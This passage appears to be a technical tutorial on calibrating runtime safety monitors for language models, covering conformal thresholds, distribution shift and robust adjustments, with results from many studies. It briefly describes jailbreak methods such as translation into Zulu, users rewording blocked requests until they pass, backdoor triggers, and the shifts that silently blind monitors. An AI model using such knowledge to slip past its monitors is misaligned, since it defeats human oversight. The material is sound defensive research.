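# Distributionally robust runtime monitors for language models: guarantees when prompts change, are new, or are adversarial

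## What a runtime monitor is and why unfamiliar prompts upset it

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system's inputs or behaviour while the system runs and can raise an alarm. On a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants, it usually checks for prompts that ask for something dangerous or outputs that should not reach the user. Developers measure a monitor's error rates on labelled examples before deploying it, but users then type prompts that the examples did not include. A distributionally robust monitor keeps its error rates below a stated limit even when the prompts in use differ from the labelled ones, as long as the difference stays within a stated bound. The method comes from work on robots and aircraft, and its application to language models is recent.

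### The parts of a monitor

The simplest thing to monitor is the user's prompt, which can be checked before the model answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the output as the model generates it, so the monitor can stop a harmful answer partway through. Other monitors use the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A small classifier on these numbers, called a probe, takes very little extra compute because the model has already produced them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. When the model works as an agent, calling tools or running code on someone's behalf, a monitor can check each action before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies this setting.

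From whatever it watches, the monitor computes a suspicion score, a number that is higher the more likely the case is to be unsafe. The score may come from a second language model trained to classify harmful text (Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice), from a probe, or from the monitored model's own uncertainty about its words. The choice matters a good deal. Schirmer and colleagues tried two scores on maths solutions written by a small model: the verdict of a separate model trained to grade each step, and the lowest probability that the writing model had assigned to any token in the step, which is free. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the grader caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions and the free score about half. (Their signal runs from unsafe at 0 to safe at 1; subtracting it from 1 gives a suspicion score.)

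The monitor compares the score *s* with a threshold *τ* and raises an alarm when *s* ≥ *τ*. When it checks an output step by step, an alarm at any step flags the whole output, so the decision depends only on the highest step score.

The operator chooses what happens after an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues list halting the answer, passing the case to a stronger checker and calling in a human reviewer. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt first, and flagged prompts were refused or sent to a weaker model. Anthropic explains on its support pages that users can turn off the switch to another model, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose a less capable model themselves.

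### Two error rates and one threshold

A monitor can go wrong in two ways. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, and the missed detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise none. With the score fixed, the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled prompts, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, and tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Safe prompts flagged (of 900) | False alarm rate | Unsafe prompts missed (of 100) | Missed detection rate |
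|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 20% | 4 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5% | 18 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1% | 45 | 45% |

The number of alarms depends on how common unsafe prompts are, although neither rate does. At threshold 0.5, on a million prompts of which 1,000 are unsafe, the monitor flags 820 of the unsafe prompts and 49,950 of the safe ones, about 61 false alarms for every real one. This is why operators tend to want false alarm rates of 1% or less, even though the monitor then misses more unsafe prompts. Some operators instead accept more false alarms to catch more unsafe prompts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) describes Anthropic as using aggressive filters, despite the false alarms, because without safeguards Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as a model the company had judged too dangerous for general release.

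The tradeoff between catching attacks and raising false alarms can also be abrupt. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get a model past its safety training. One attack appends an odd string of text to a harmful request. A detector on the model Llama-2 caught 11% of these prompts at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Their scores lay in a narrow band, so a small change in the threshold was enough to catch the rest.

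### The calibration set and the assumption behind it

Counts like those in the table come from a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training that the developer uses to set the threshold. To draw conclusions about future prompts from these examples, the developer assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration and new examples could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability. This holds, for example, when all of them are independent draws from the same source.

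Suppose 99 safe calibration prompts and one new safe prompt are ranked by suspicion score. If the 100 prompts are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new prompt is equally likely to land in any place, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. A threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score therefore gives a false alarm rate of 5%. This holds however good or bad the score is, so conformal prediction, the method built on this argument, works with any classifier. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ranking but notes that the guarantee covers only one new prompt. All later prompts are compared with the same calibration set, so if that set is unrepresentative by chance, the monitor errs too often on the whole stream.

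Without exchangeability, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On further Dolly prompts the rate stayed near 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, one detector's rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. The small calibration sample does not explain the increase, because chance variation with 200 prompts could raise the rate only to about 9%, and calibrating on 200 ToxicChat prompts gave lower rates.

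Raising the threshold to suit real users brought the false alarm rate on Llama-2 back to 5.4%, but it also cut average detection across twelve kinds of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57%. Much of the earlier protection had come from a threshold that was too low for the traffic.

### How prompts shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the calibration set and the one the monitor encounters in use. It arises in several ways, each of which harms the monitor differently.

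The change that looks mildest is a new mix of familiar kinds of prompt. When the school term starts, for example, a general-purpose assistant gets fewer recipe requests and more chemistry homework. Every kind of prompt was in the calibration set, and only the proportions have changed. The monitor's overall error rate can still change, because it is an average over kinds, weighted by how common each one is. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, the Llama-2 detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 93.6% of the jailbreaks from a method that evolves prompt templates, but only 3.4% of those that rely on translation into Zulu. With nine template attacks for every Zulu one, it would miss about 15% of attacks overall; with the proportions reversed, it would miss about 88%. Qian and colleagues deliberately designed their detector to report new kinds of attack and not a switch between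 known ones. The Llama-2 detector's results suggest that known kinds can also do a lot of harm when the monitor uses one threshold for every kind.

Scores also vary between kinds of safe prompt. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by checking whether the model accepts proposed tokens at an unusually low rate. On ordinary prompts, the average rate ranges from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for school maths. Prompts with a trigger score far below both, so the rate still distinguishes them when the task changes, but a threshold set just under the maths scores would wrongly flag many news summaries.

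Prompts can also be of a wholly new kind. For example, an assistant that used to receive short questions gains a file-upload button, and people start pasting in whole contracts. The Gemini probes, trained on short inputs, did not generalise to long ones, and training on long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a guardrail for AI agents that works by text similarity. At the calibrated threshold, it raised no alarm on 192 legitimate cases for either of two models. On 192 legitimate tasks with new templates and new source formats, it flagged 15 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 from the other (35.9%). Because templates and formats changed together, the experiment does not show which caused the false alarms.

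A monitor can start making more errors when the labelling policy changes, even if the prompts don't. Suppose a company decides that questions about drug doses, which its reviewers used to mark as safe, now count as unsafe. The prompts, their scores and the threshold stay the same, but every dose question the monitor doesn't flag is now a missed detection instead of a correct decision. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that successive releases of Llama Guard came with different lists of hazards.

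The monitored model can also change, for example when a supplier replaces it with a newer release. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) points out that a probe is fitted once, on one version of the model, while versions and policies keep changing. Shire and Kim fitted probes on one version of a model, set the threshold for 1% false alarms, and applied both, unchanged, to the next version with the same prompts. When Mistral-7B went from its raw form to its instruction-tuned form, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When the instruction-tuned model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, detection instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

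In both cases the probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, and it fell by less than 0.006. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the order stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.8, every safe prompt that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8 now raises an alarm.

How often this happens depends on the update. In the first group that Shire and Kim tested, mostly raw models turned into instruction-tuned ones, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second group, later releases and training stages of models that were mostly tuned already, it doubled or halved in three of nine. The groups also differ in how the prompts were formatted, so the type of update may not explain the difference. Updates can also worsen a monitor's ranking. *Do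 Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found large drops in AUROC in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, a way to retrain a model that takes relatively little compute, and in at most about 3% after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

A monitor's threshold can fail even when only the instruction around the user's question changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a rule for when a model should answer or abstain, which needs a threshold just as a monitor does. A threshold set on one prompt template to keep errors within 10% gave 20.3% errors on a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 7.8% on one that asked for formal language.

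Last, people write prompts to defeat the monitor. If the monitor blocks a request, the user may reword it until it gets through. The new distribution of prompts then depends on the monitor, so fixing the monitor can cause another shift.

### Why the failure is silent

A monitor that has drifted keeps producing scores and decisions as before, so its failure is harder to notice than that of a web server, which returns errors when it breaks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%. No error signal appears until someone supplies the correct labels, which typically do not arrive in real time in production. Periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks. Schirmer and colleagues note that a group of experts would ideally review every output, but this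 is too expensive at the scale of a public chatbot.

Operators can count alarms, but the count is a poor measure of detection, because a fall may mean fewer attacks or more misses. The Mistral update that halved detection also cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, so an operator who relied only on user complaints would have taken it for an improvement. Users may complain about false alarms, but a person who gets a harmful answer past the monitor has no reason to report it.

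Tests can also mislead. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* describes an earlier evaluation that drew its test cases from the same templates as its calibration cases. In that evaluation, the calibrated threshold gave no false alarms, but it also missed all 13 cases it should have caught.

### Where the method comes from

Runtime monitoring of language models grew out of runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes it as a lightweight complement to model checking that analyses what a system does as it runs, whereas model checking explores a complete model of the system in advance. In the classic form, someone writes a requirement as a formula, such as that an aircraft's height must stay at or above 60 feet for a given period, and a program checks the running system against it. No such formula exists for "this prompt asks for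 help with a crime", so monitors for language models use a learned score instead, which is why they need labels and calibration.

Researchers on robots and aircraft had already faced the statistical side of the problem, because they wanted to predict violations before they happened, and predictions can be wrong. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) attached a probability guarantee to such predictions and tested it on a simulated fighter jet and a simulated self-driving car. The guarantee assumed that the system in use behaves like the one that supplied the calibration data, which is rarely true of a robot developed in a simulator. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, made the guarantee hold for every distribution within a fixed distance of the simulator's. To their knowledge, their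 algorithms were the first statistically valid ones for this setting. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the algorithms to drone swarms.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, November 2025) is a vision paper that proposes applying distributionally robust and conformal monitors to language models, but does not build one. Ferrando calls these monitors "directly relevant to LLMs exposed to novel prompts or adversarial contexts". He also credits both kinds with handling a changed distribution, though the conformal monitor he cites, from the jet and car work, loses its guarantee under shift. Schirmer and colleagues have since built conformal monitors for language models, and these too assume that the calibration data is exchangeable with the prompts in use.

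To close that gap, a developer first calibrates a threshold on prompts like those already collected, then tightens it to allow for a bounded shift. The developer can also add prediction so that the alarm comes before the harm. To set the bound, the developer measures how far the prompts have shifted, and updates the threshold when they have shifted too far. The next step is to test the monitor on kinds of prompt that the calibration set lacked, and the last is to judge how well the guarantee holds against someone who writes prompts to break it.

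## Setting the alarm threshold when new prompts resemble the calibration prompts

A developer has 999 harmful prompts, labelled by reviewers and kept out of training, and wants a monitor that misses at most 5% of harmful prompts. The developer scores all 999 and sets the threshold *τ* at the 50th smallest score. This method is called split conformal prediction because it splits the labelled data into one part for training the score and another for calibrating the threshold. It assumes that new harmful prompts are exchangeable with the 999. To allow for a bounded shift in the prompts, the developer starts from the 50th smallest score and lowers the threshold.

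### Why the 50th smallest score works

The monitor misses a new harmful prompt only if the prompt's score is below *τ*, the 50th smallest of the 999 calibration scores. At most 49 calibration scores can then be at or below the new score, so it ranks among the lowest 50 of all 1,000 scores. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so the probability of a miss is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because a prompt that scores exactly *τ* raises an alarm.

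With *n* harmful calibration prompts and a target *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. The added 1 counts the new prompt. With fewer than 19 harmful prompts and a 5% target, *k* is zero and the monitor can guarantee the target only by flagging everything, which is called a vacuous guarantee.

Allowing fewer missed detections raises the false alarm rate. As a toy model, suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for safe prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 3 − 1.645 = 1.355 misses 5% of harmful prompts and flags about 8.8% of safe ones. If the developer allows only 1% missed detections, the threshold falls to about 0.67 and the false alarm rate rises to 25%.

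Ranking safe prompts instead, as in the earlier example with 99 of them, limits false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for a classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages. The classifier caught 70% of the toxic comments with false alarms limited to 10%.

Each version needs labelled examples of only one kind, safe or harmful. Because the 999 prompts are all harmful, the 5% limit still holds if attacks become ten times as common, as long as the attacks themselves look the same. The versions differ in practice because safe prompts are plentiful, while a new service may have few confirmed harmful ones.

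### When some misses are worse than others

Counting misses treats an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that can only shrink as the rule becomes more cautious. For a monitor, the loss on a harmful prompt could be 0 if it raises an alarm and otherwise a severity between 0 and 1. If *R̂*(*τ*) is the average loss on the *n* harmful calibration prompts at threshold *τ*, the developer picks the largest *τ* for which

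*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R̂*(*τ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The expected loss on a new harmful prompt is then at most *α*. The term 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the new prompt having the worst possible loss (for losses up to *B*, it becomes *B*/(*n* + 1)). If the developer could also see the new prompt's loss, they could pick the largest threshold that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 prompts within *α*. The real threshold is never higher than this one, so its loss on the new prompt is never larger. The hypothetical threshold depends only on the collection of prompts, not their order, so by exchangeability the new prompt's expected loss at that threshold, given the collection, is the average over the collection, which is at most *α*.

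If every miss counts as 1, the formula in the running example becomes (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05. This allows at most 49 misses among the 999 prompts, so the threshold is again the 50th smallest score.

The condition on the loss rules out some natural targets, such as limiting false alarms to a fifth of all alarms. Raising the threshold removes true alarms as well as false ones, so the share of false alarms can go up or down. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can move both ways, the formula can give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other methods, such as Learn then Test, handle these targets by testing each candidate threshold separately.

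### What the 5% is an average of

The 5% is an average over harmful prompts and over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Both averages can hide trouble.

Suppose that 95% of harmful prompts are in English and 5% in Zulu. A monitor that catches every English one and no Zulu one misses exactly 5%, so it still meets a 5% guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with two groups of people, and note that no method can in general guarantee the error rate for every individual input. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group if the monitor can tell which group a new prompt belongs to. This works for languages but is harder for topics, which the monitor has to guess. Separate thresholds also leave less data for each one. With ten topics of about 100 harmful prompts each, each topic's threshold is the 5th smallest of about 100 scores.

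Thresholds set from so few prompts vary a lot between calibration sets. Once the developer fixes the threshold, the monitor's true missed detection rate may be above or below 5%. For continuous scores, this rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. For 90% of calibration sets, the rate lies between about 3.9% and 6.2% with 999 prompts, and between about 2% and 9% with 99 prompts. Even with 999 prompts, nearly half of calibration sets give a true rate above 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

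*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the false-alarm rate varies across calibration draws for an email filter with a 1% limit on false alarms. The average rate was 0.6% with either 100 or 2,000 legitimate calibration emails. With 100, the standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, so some draws exceeded the limit. With 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

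### A promise about the threshold in use

An operator who calibrates once and then screens millions of prompts may not care about the average over calibration sets that were never drawn. The high-probability version limits the chance of an unlucky one. The developer chooses a failure probability *δ* as well as *α*, and the procedure ensures that

P(true missed detection rate ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where the probability is over calibration sets. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, do this with an upper confidence bound. For each threshold, the developer computes a number *U*(*τ*) that exceeds the true rate with probability at least 1 − *δ*, and then picks the largest *τ* for which *U*(*τ*) ≤ *α*. Because the true rate only rises with the threshold, a bound that is valid at each threshold separately is enough.

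The choice of bound matters. The table compares several bounds on the running example with *δ* = 5%. The last column gives the toy model's false alarm rate at the threshold's typical position.

| Rule | Misses allowed among 999 | Threshold | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 49 | 50th smallest | 8.8% |
| 95% confidence, exact binomial bound | 38 | 39th smallest | 10.8% |
| 95% confidence, Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 35 | 36th smallest | 11.5% |
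| 95% confidence, simple Hoeffding bound | 11 | 12th smallest | 23% |

Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration and recommend the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is 0 or 1, as it is when a monitor either catches a prompt or misses it. With the binomial bound, the confidence requirement raises the false alarm rate by about two percentage points.

Guaranteeing the miss rate with confidence 1 − *δ* also takes more data than guaranteeing it on average. A threshold that misses 5% of harmful prompts has a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing none of *n* harmful calibration prompts, and this chance must be at most *δ*. At *δ* = 5%, the developer needs at least 59 harmful prompts, against 19 for the average guarantee. For a 1% miss rate, the minimums are 299 and 99. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces these thresholds and minimum sample sizes to Neyman–Pearson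 classification, which is older than language model monitors and limits one type of error while minimising the other.

The average guarantee suits a developer who has little data, or who recalibrates often enough for lucky and unlucky calibration samples to balance out. The high-probability guarantee suits a threshold that will stay in place for months, or a setting where one bad calibration would do serious harm. Both assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

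### One threshold against sequential tests

A monitor that checks an output step by step has many chances to raise a false alarm, so Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole outputs. They flip their safety signal into a suspicion score, take the highest step score from each safe calibration output, and choose a threshold that limits how often this number exceeds it. The steps can depend on each other in any way, and outputs can be of any length. They tested both versions of the method, the average one (CRC) and the high-probability one (UCB).

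They compared these with a more elaborate monitor from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). At each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are for outputs that fail than for outputs that succeed, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a limit. This is a sequential hypothesis test, a tool that can also detect shifts in the prompts. The "anytime" version fixes the limit at 1/*α*, which needs no calibration if the ratios are exact. The "PAC" ("probably approximately correct") version calibrates the limit on the highest ratio that each successful output reached, as UCB calibrates on the highest score.

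The first comparison used step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style maths questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B 26%. Another model, trained to grade each step, supplied the scores. Over ten runs, all the monitors kept false alarms within their limits except the anytime version, which exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. This is probably because its guarantee assumes exact ratios, but it learns them from data. Sadhuka and colleagues saw a closely related rule exceed its limit on two of their own datasets.

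The anytime version also caught the most wrong solutions at low targets, though it exceeded the limit to do so. UCB and the PAC version caught similar numbers, and CRC caught more than UCB because its threshold is less conservative. The single-threshold monitors raised alarms much earlier, about halfway through the solution.

The other two datasets concern harm. Anthropic's red-teaming data consists of conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave. Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard to score each conversation after every turn. FineHarm contains single exchanges, which they scored token by token with a small model fine-tuned for that dataset. All monitors kept false alarms within the limit on both datasets.

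| Dataset | Source of the score | Unsafe outputs caught | Highest detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red teaming | Llama Guard, used as released | below 80% | PAC version of e-valuator |
| FineHarm | Model fine-tuned on the dataset's training split | close to 100% | CRC and UCB |

The single thresholds were again faster on both. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the unsafe outputs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches the obvious cases and misses those that go wrong late will look fast. This may explain part of the difference on MATH, where the sequential tests caught somewhat more.

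Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of baseline. A single calibrated threshold on the raw score kept false alarms within the limit but caught fewer failures than the sequential test, and caught them later. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, with a 40% limit on false alarms, the single threshold caught 36% of failures and the sequential test caught 78%. The actual false alarm rates were 12% and 31%, so the single threshold left most of its allowance unused. The HotpotQA score came from asking Claude Haiku 3.5 to state a probability. Such answers tend to bunch at a few round numbers, which could explain the gap. A sequential test can also add up weak evidence from several steps, which helps less when one step already gives a strong signal. On current evidence, a single threshold is a sensible default when the score is strong and fine-grained,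 and a sequential test is worth trying otherwise.

Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated for missed detections on MATH, and the missed-detection rate stayed within the limit. They say e-valuator cannot guarantee such a limit, though Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses in their test would control missed detections instead. False alarms were higher for Claude than for Mistral. Claude makes few mistakes, leaving fewer wrong solutions to calibrate on, which forces a more cautious threshold. Its mistakes may also be harder for the grader to spot.

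### Calibration cannot repair a weak score

Calibration controls the error rate it targets, but the other error rate depends on how well the score separates harmful from safe outputs. In the toy model, if harmful scores come from N(1,1) instead of N(3,1), the missed detection rate is still 5%, but the false alarm rate rises from 8.8% to 74%. If the score is random noise, the monitor has to flag 95% of all outputs to keep missed detections at 5%. The results from MATH follow this pattern. Detection fell for all four monitors, including the sequential ones, when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the grader with the writing model's own token probabilities, which caught only about half of the wrong solutions at a 30% limit.

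A score can also rank prompts well but take too few distinct values to set a threshold precisely. Bista and colleagues asked two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing, though most of the emails to be caught were spam rather than phishing. Across 39,935 emails, Claude gave only 11 different probabilities and GPT-4o only 10. The researchers set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate, either by ordinary tuning on a validation set or by conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails.

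| Score | Tuned: false alarms | Tuned: detection | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT (1,176 values) | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (11 values) | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o (10 values) | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The tuned thresholds exceeded the false alarm limit for both general-purpose models. The conformal thresholds stayed within it, but GPT-4o gave so many legitimate emails the same high scores that its threshold had to move past a whole block of them. This cut the false alarm rate to a tenth of what was allowed and reduced detection. Averaging three answers per email, sampled with some randomness, gave 105 different values and raised detection to 73.2% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80%, but chance then affected the decision on 17% of emails, which makes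 it harder to explain to a user why a message was blocked.

Bista and colleagues sum this up as "Calibration is not discrimination". Conformal prediction only chooses a point on the tradeoff that the score already offers, so someone who knew the test labels could have found the same thresholds without it. But conformal prediction lets the developer choose that point before deployment and know that the limit holds.

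Some monitors return only "block" or "allow", so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the instructions instead. The method generates 20 versions of the system prompt that tells a model how to judge requests and computes an exact binomial bound on each version's missed detection rate. Among the versions whose bound meets the target, it keeps the one that blocks the fewest safe requests. Testing 20 versions makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the method divides the allowed failure probability by 20. In 4 of 12 settings no version passed. A second procedure, which rewrites the instructions in response to the bounds, found a passing version in all 12, but meeting a strict target could mean blocking many safe inputs. On one set of documents with hidden malicious instructions,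 the version that met a 10% target with GPT-4o-mini as the judge missed 2% of attacks and blocked 42% of safe inputs.

The same risk arises if a developer tries several scores and keeps whichever looks best on the 999 calibration prompts. Those prompts have then helped build the monitor, so new prompts are no longer exchangeable with them. Bista and colleagues therefore advise freezing the whole scoring pipeline before calibrating on fresh examples, recalibrating after any change to the model or its instructions, and rejecting any score that catches too little at the required false alarm rate.

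## Tightening the threshold to allow for a bounded shift

Setting the threshold at the 50th smallest of the 999 harmful scores keeps missed detections at 5% only while new harmful prompts resemble those 999. New data can differ from the original even when it is collected the same way. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures, accuracy fell below the published figures by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) take this as a reason to plan for a shift in advance. Their method keeps the score and the calibration set but lowers the 5% target. The developer decides how large a shift to allow for, calculates the miss rate on calibration prompts that would rise to 5% under the worst such shift, and sets the threshold for that lower rate.

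### Which shifts to allow for

Let *P* be the distribution that produced the harmful calibration prompts and *Q* the distribution of harmful prompts in use. The developer does not know *Q* but assumes that it lies within a fixed distance of *P*, called the radius *ρ*. The distributions within that distance form the ambiguity set, and the guarantee must hold for every one of them.

Cauchois and colleagues measure the distance with an *f*-divergence. For each prompt *x*, the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is the number of times more common the prompt is in use than in calibration. An *f*-divergence takes a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, applies it to each ratio, and averages the results over the calibration distribution:

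*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = E_P[*f*(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*))].

If nothing has shifted, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Different functions give different distances:

- *f*(*t*) = ½|*t* − 1| gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same event.
- *f*(*t*) = *t* ln *t* gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the calibration distribution.
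- *f*(*t*) = ½(*t* − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

Suppose that 90% of the harmful calibration prompts ask for phishing emails and 10% for malware, and that the split in use is 80% to 20%. The ratios of the share in use to the share in calibration are 0.89 for phishing and 2 for malware. The total variation distance between the two splits is 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.044 and the chi-square divergence is 0.056, so a radius can be interpreted only if the developer specifies which measure it uses.

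The distance is measured over harmful prompts only, because the 5% target applies only to them. A large shift among harmful prompts can therefore be invisible in the traffic as a whole. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a tenth of the harmful ones change to a new kind, all traffic shifts by a total variation distance of only 0.0001, but the harmful prompts shift by 0.1. The developer has to estimate or choose the radius, which is a separate problem, and an attacker need not stay within it.

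### Why the scores cannot shift more than the prompts

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible prompt, but the monitor only uses the prompt's score, which is a single number. By the data-processing inequality, if the distribution of prompts has shifted by at most *ρ*, the distribution of scores has also shifted by at most *ρ*.

For total variation, this holds because the prompts that score below 0.4 form a set, and the probability of any set of prompts changes by at most the distance between the prompt distributions. For the other divergences, grouping prompts that share a score replaces their separate ratios with an average. Because *f* is convex, its value at an average is no larger than the average of its values, so grouping cannot increase the divergence. If phishing and malware prompts had identical scores, the change from 90/10 to 80/20 would not change the score distribution.

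The inequality assumes that the scoring function stays the same before and after the shift. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to language models that can decline to answer, and explicitly requires the model and the verifier that scores it to stay fixed. The model updates that Shire and Kim studied violate this assumption, because the scores changed while the prompts stayed the same. To allow for an update, a developer has to bound the shift in the scores directly.

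### The worst shift at a given threshold

Fix a threshold *τ*. Let *a* be the probability that a harmful prompt scores below it under the calibration distribution, and *b* the same probability in use. To see how large *b* can be, sort all harmful prompts into two groups, missed and caught. The data-processing inequality applies to this grouping too, so

*a* · *f*(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *a*) · *f*((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) ≤ *ρ*.

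No shift in the ambiguity set can produce a *b* that violates this inequality, and every *b* that satisfies it can occur. If each missed prompt becomes *b*/*a* times as common as before and each caught prompt (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) times as common, the new distribution has a miss rate of *b*, and its divergence from *P* is exactly the left-hand side. The worst-case miss rate is therefore the largest *b* that satisfies the inequality.

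To apply this result, the developer fixes *b* at the target *α* = 0.05 and solves for *a*. The left-hand side is zero at *a* = 0.05 and grows as *a* falls, so a binary search quickly finds the value of *a* at which it reaches *ρ*. This value is the adjusted target, *α*′. It depends on *f*, *ρ* and *α* but not on how the scores are distributed. As Cauchois and colleagues describe it, the worst-case quantile over the ambiguity set is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a stricter level.

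The developer then applies the ranking rule with *α*′ in place of *α*, which keeps the average miss rate on calibration-like prompts to at most *α*′. The worst-case miss rate rises more and more slowly as *a* grows (it is a concave function of *a*), so variation between calibration sets cannot raise its average. The average worst-case miss rate is therefore at most *α*.

### Total variation: subtracting the radius

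With *f*(*t*) = ½|*t* − 1|, the left-hand side reduces to *b* − *a*, so the worst-case miss rate is *a* + *ρ* and the adjusted target is *α* − *ρ*. Zhao and colleagues used this subtraction in their verifiers for aircraft and drones. A radius of 0.03 lowers the target from 5% to 2%, which moves the threshold from the 50th smallest score to the 20th. In the toy model, where safe scores are centred on 0 and harmful ones on 3, the threshold falls from 1.355 to about 0.95, and the false alarm rate rises from 8.8% to about 17%.

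With a radius of 0.05 or more, the monitor has to flag everything, because the ambiguity set then includes a shift in which 5% of harmful prompts get past any threshold, and those prompts account for all the misses allowed. More calibration data does not help.

Cauchois and colleagues prove their theorem for functions *f* that grow faster than linearly, which excludes total variation. The subtraction is still valid for total variation because, at any fixed threshold, the miss rate in use exceeds the calibration miss rate by at most *ρ*, and averaging over calibration sets preserves this bound. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives this argument and sharpens it by showing that only the one-sided gap matters, which is the largest increase in the share of cases below any threshold. A shift that makes harmful prompts easier to recognise therefore needs no allowance, however large it is.

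A developer can combine the two corrections to get 95% confidence in the specific threshold in use, rather than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. The worst-case formula holds for each calibration set separately, so it is enough to be 95% confident that the miss rate on calibration-like prompts is at most 2%. The exact binomial bound then allows 12 misses among the 999 prompts, compared with 38 when there is no shift. This sets the threshold at the 13th smallest score and gives the toy model a false alarm rate of about 22%. The smallest usable calibration set grows from 59 harmful prompts to 149.

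### KL and chi-square: searching for the level

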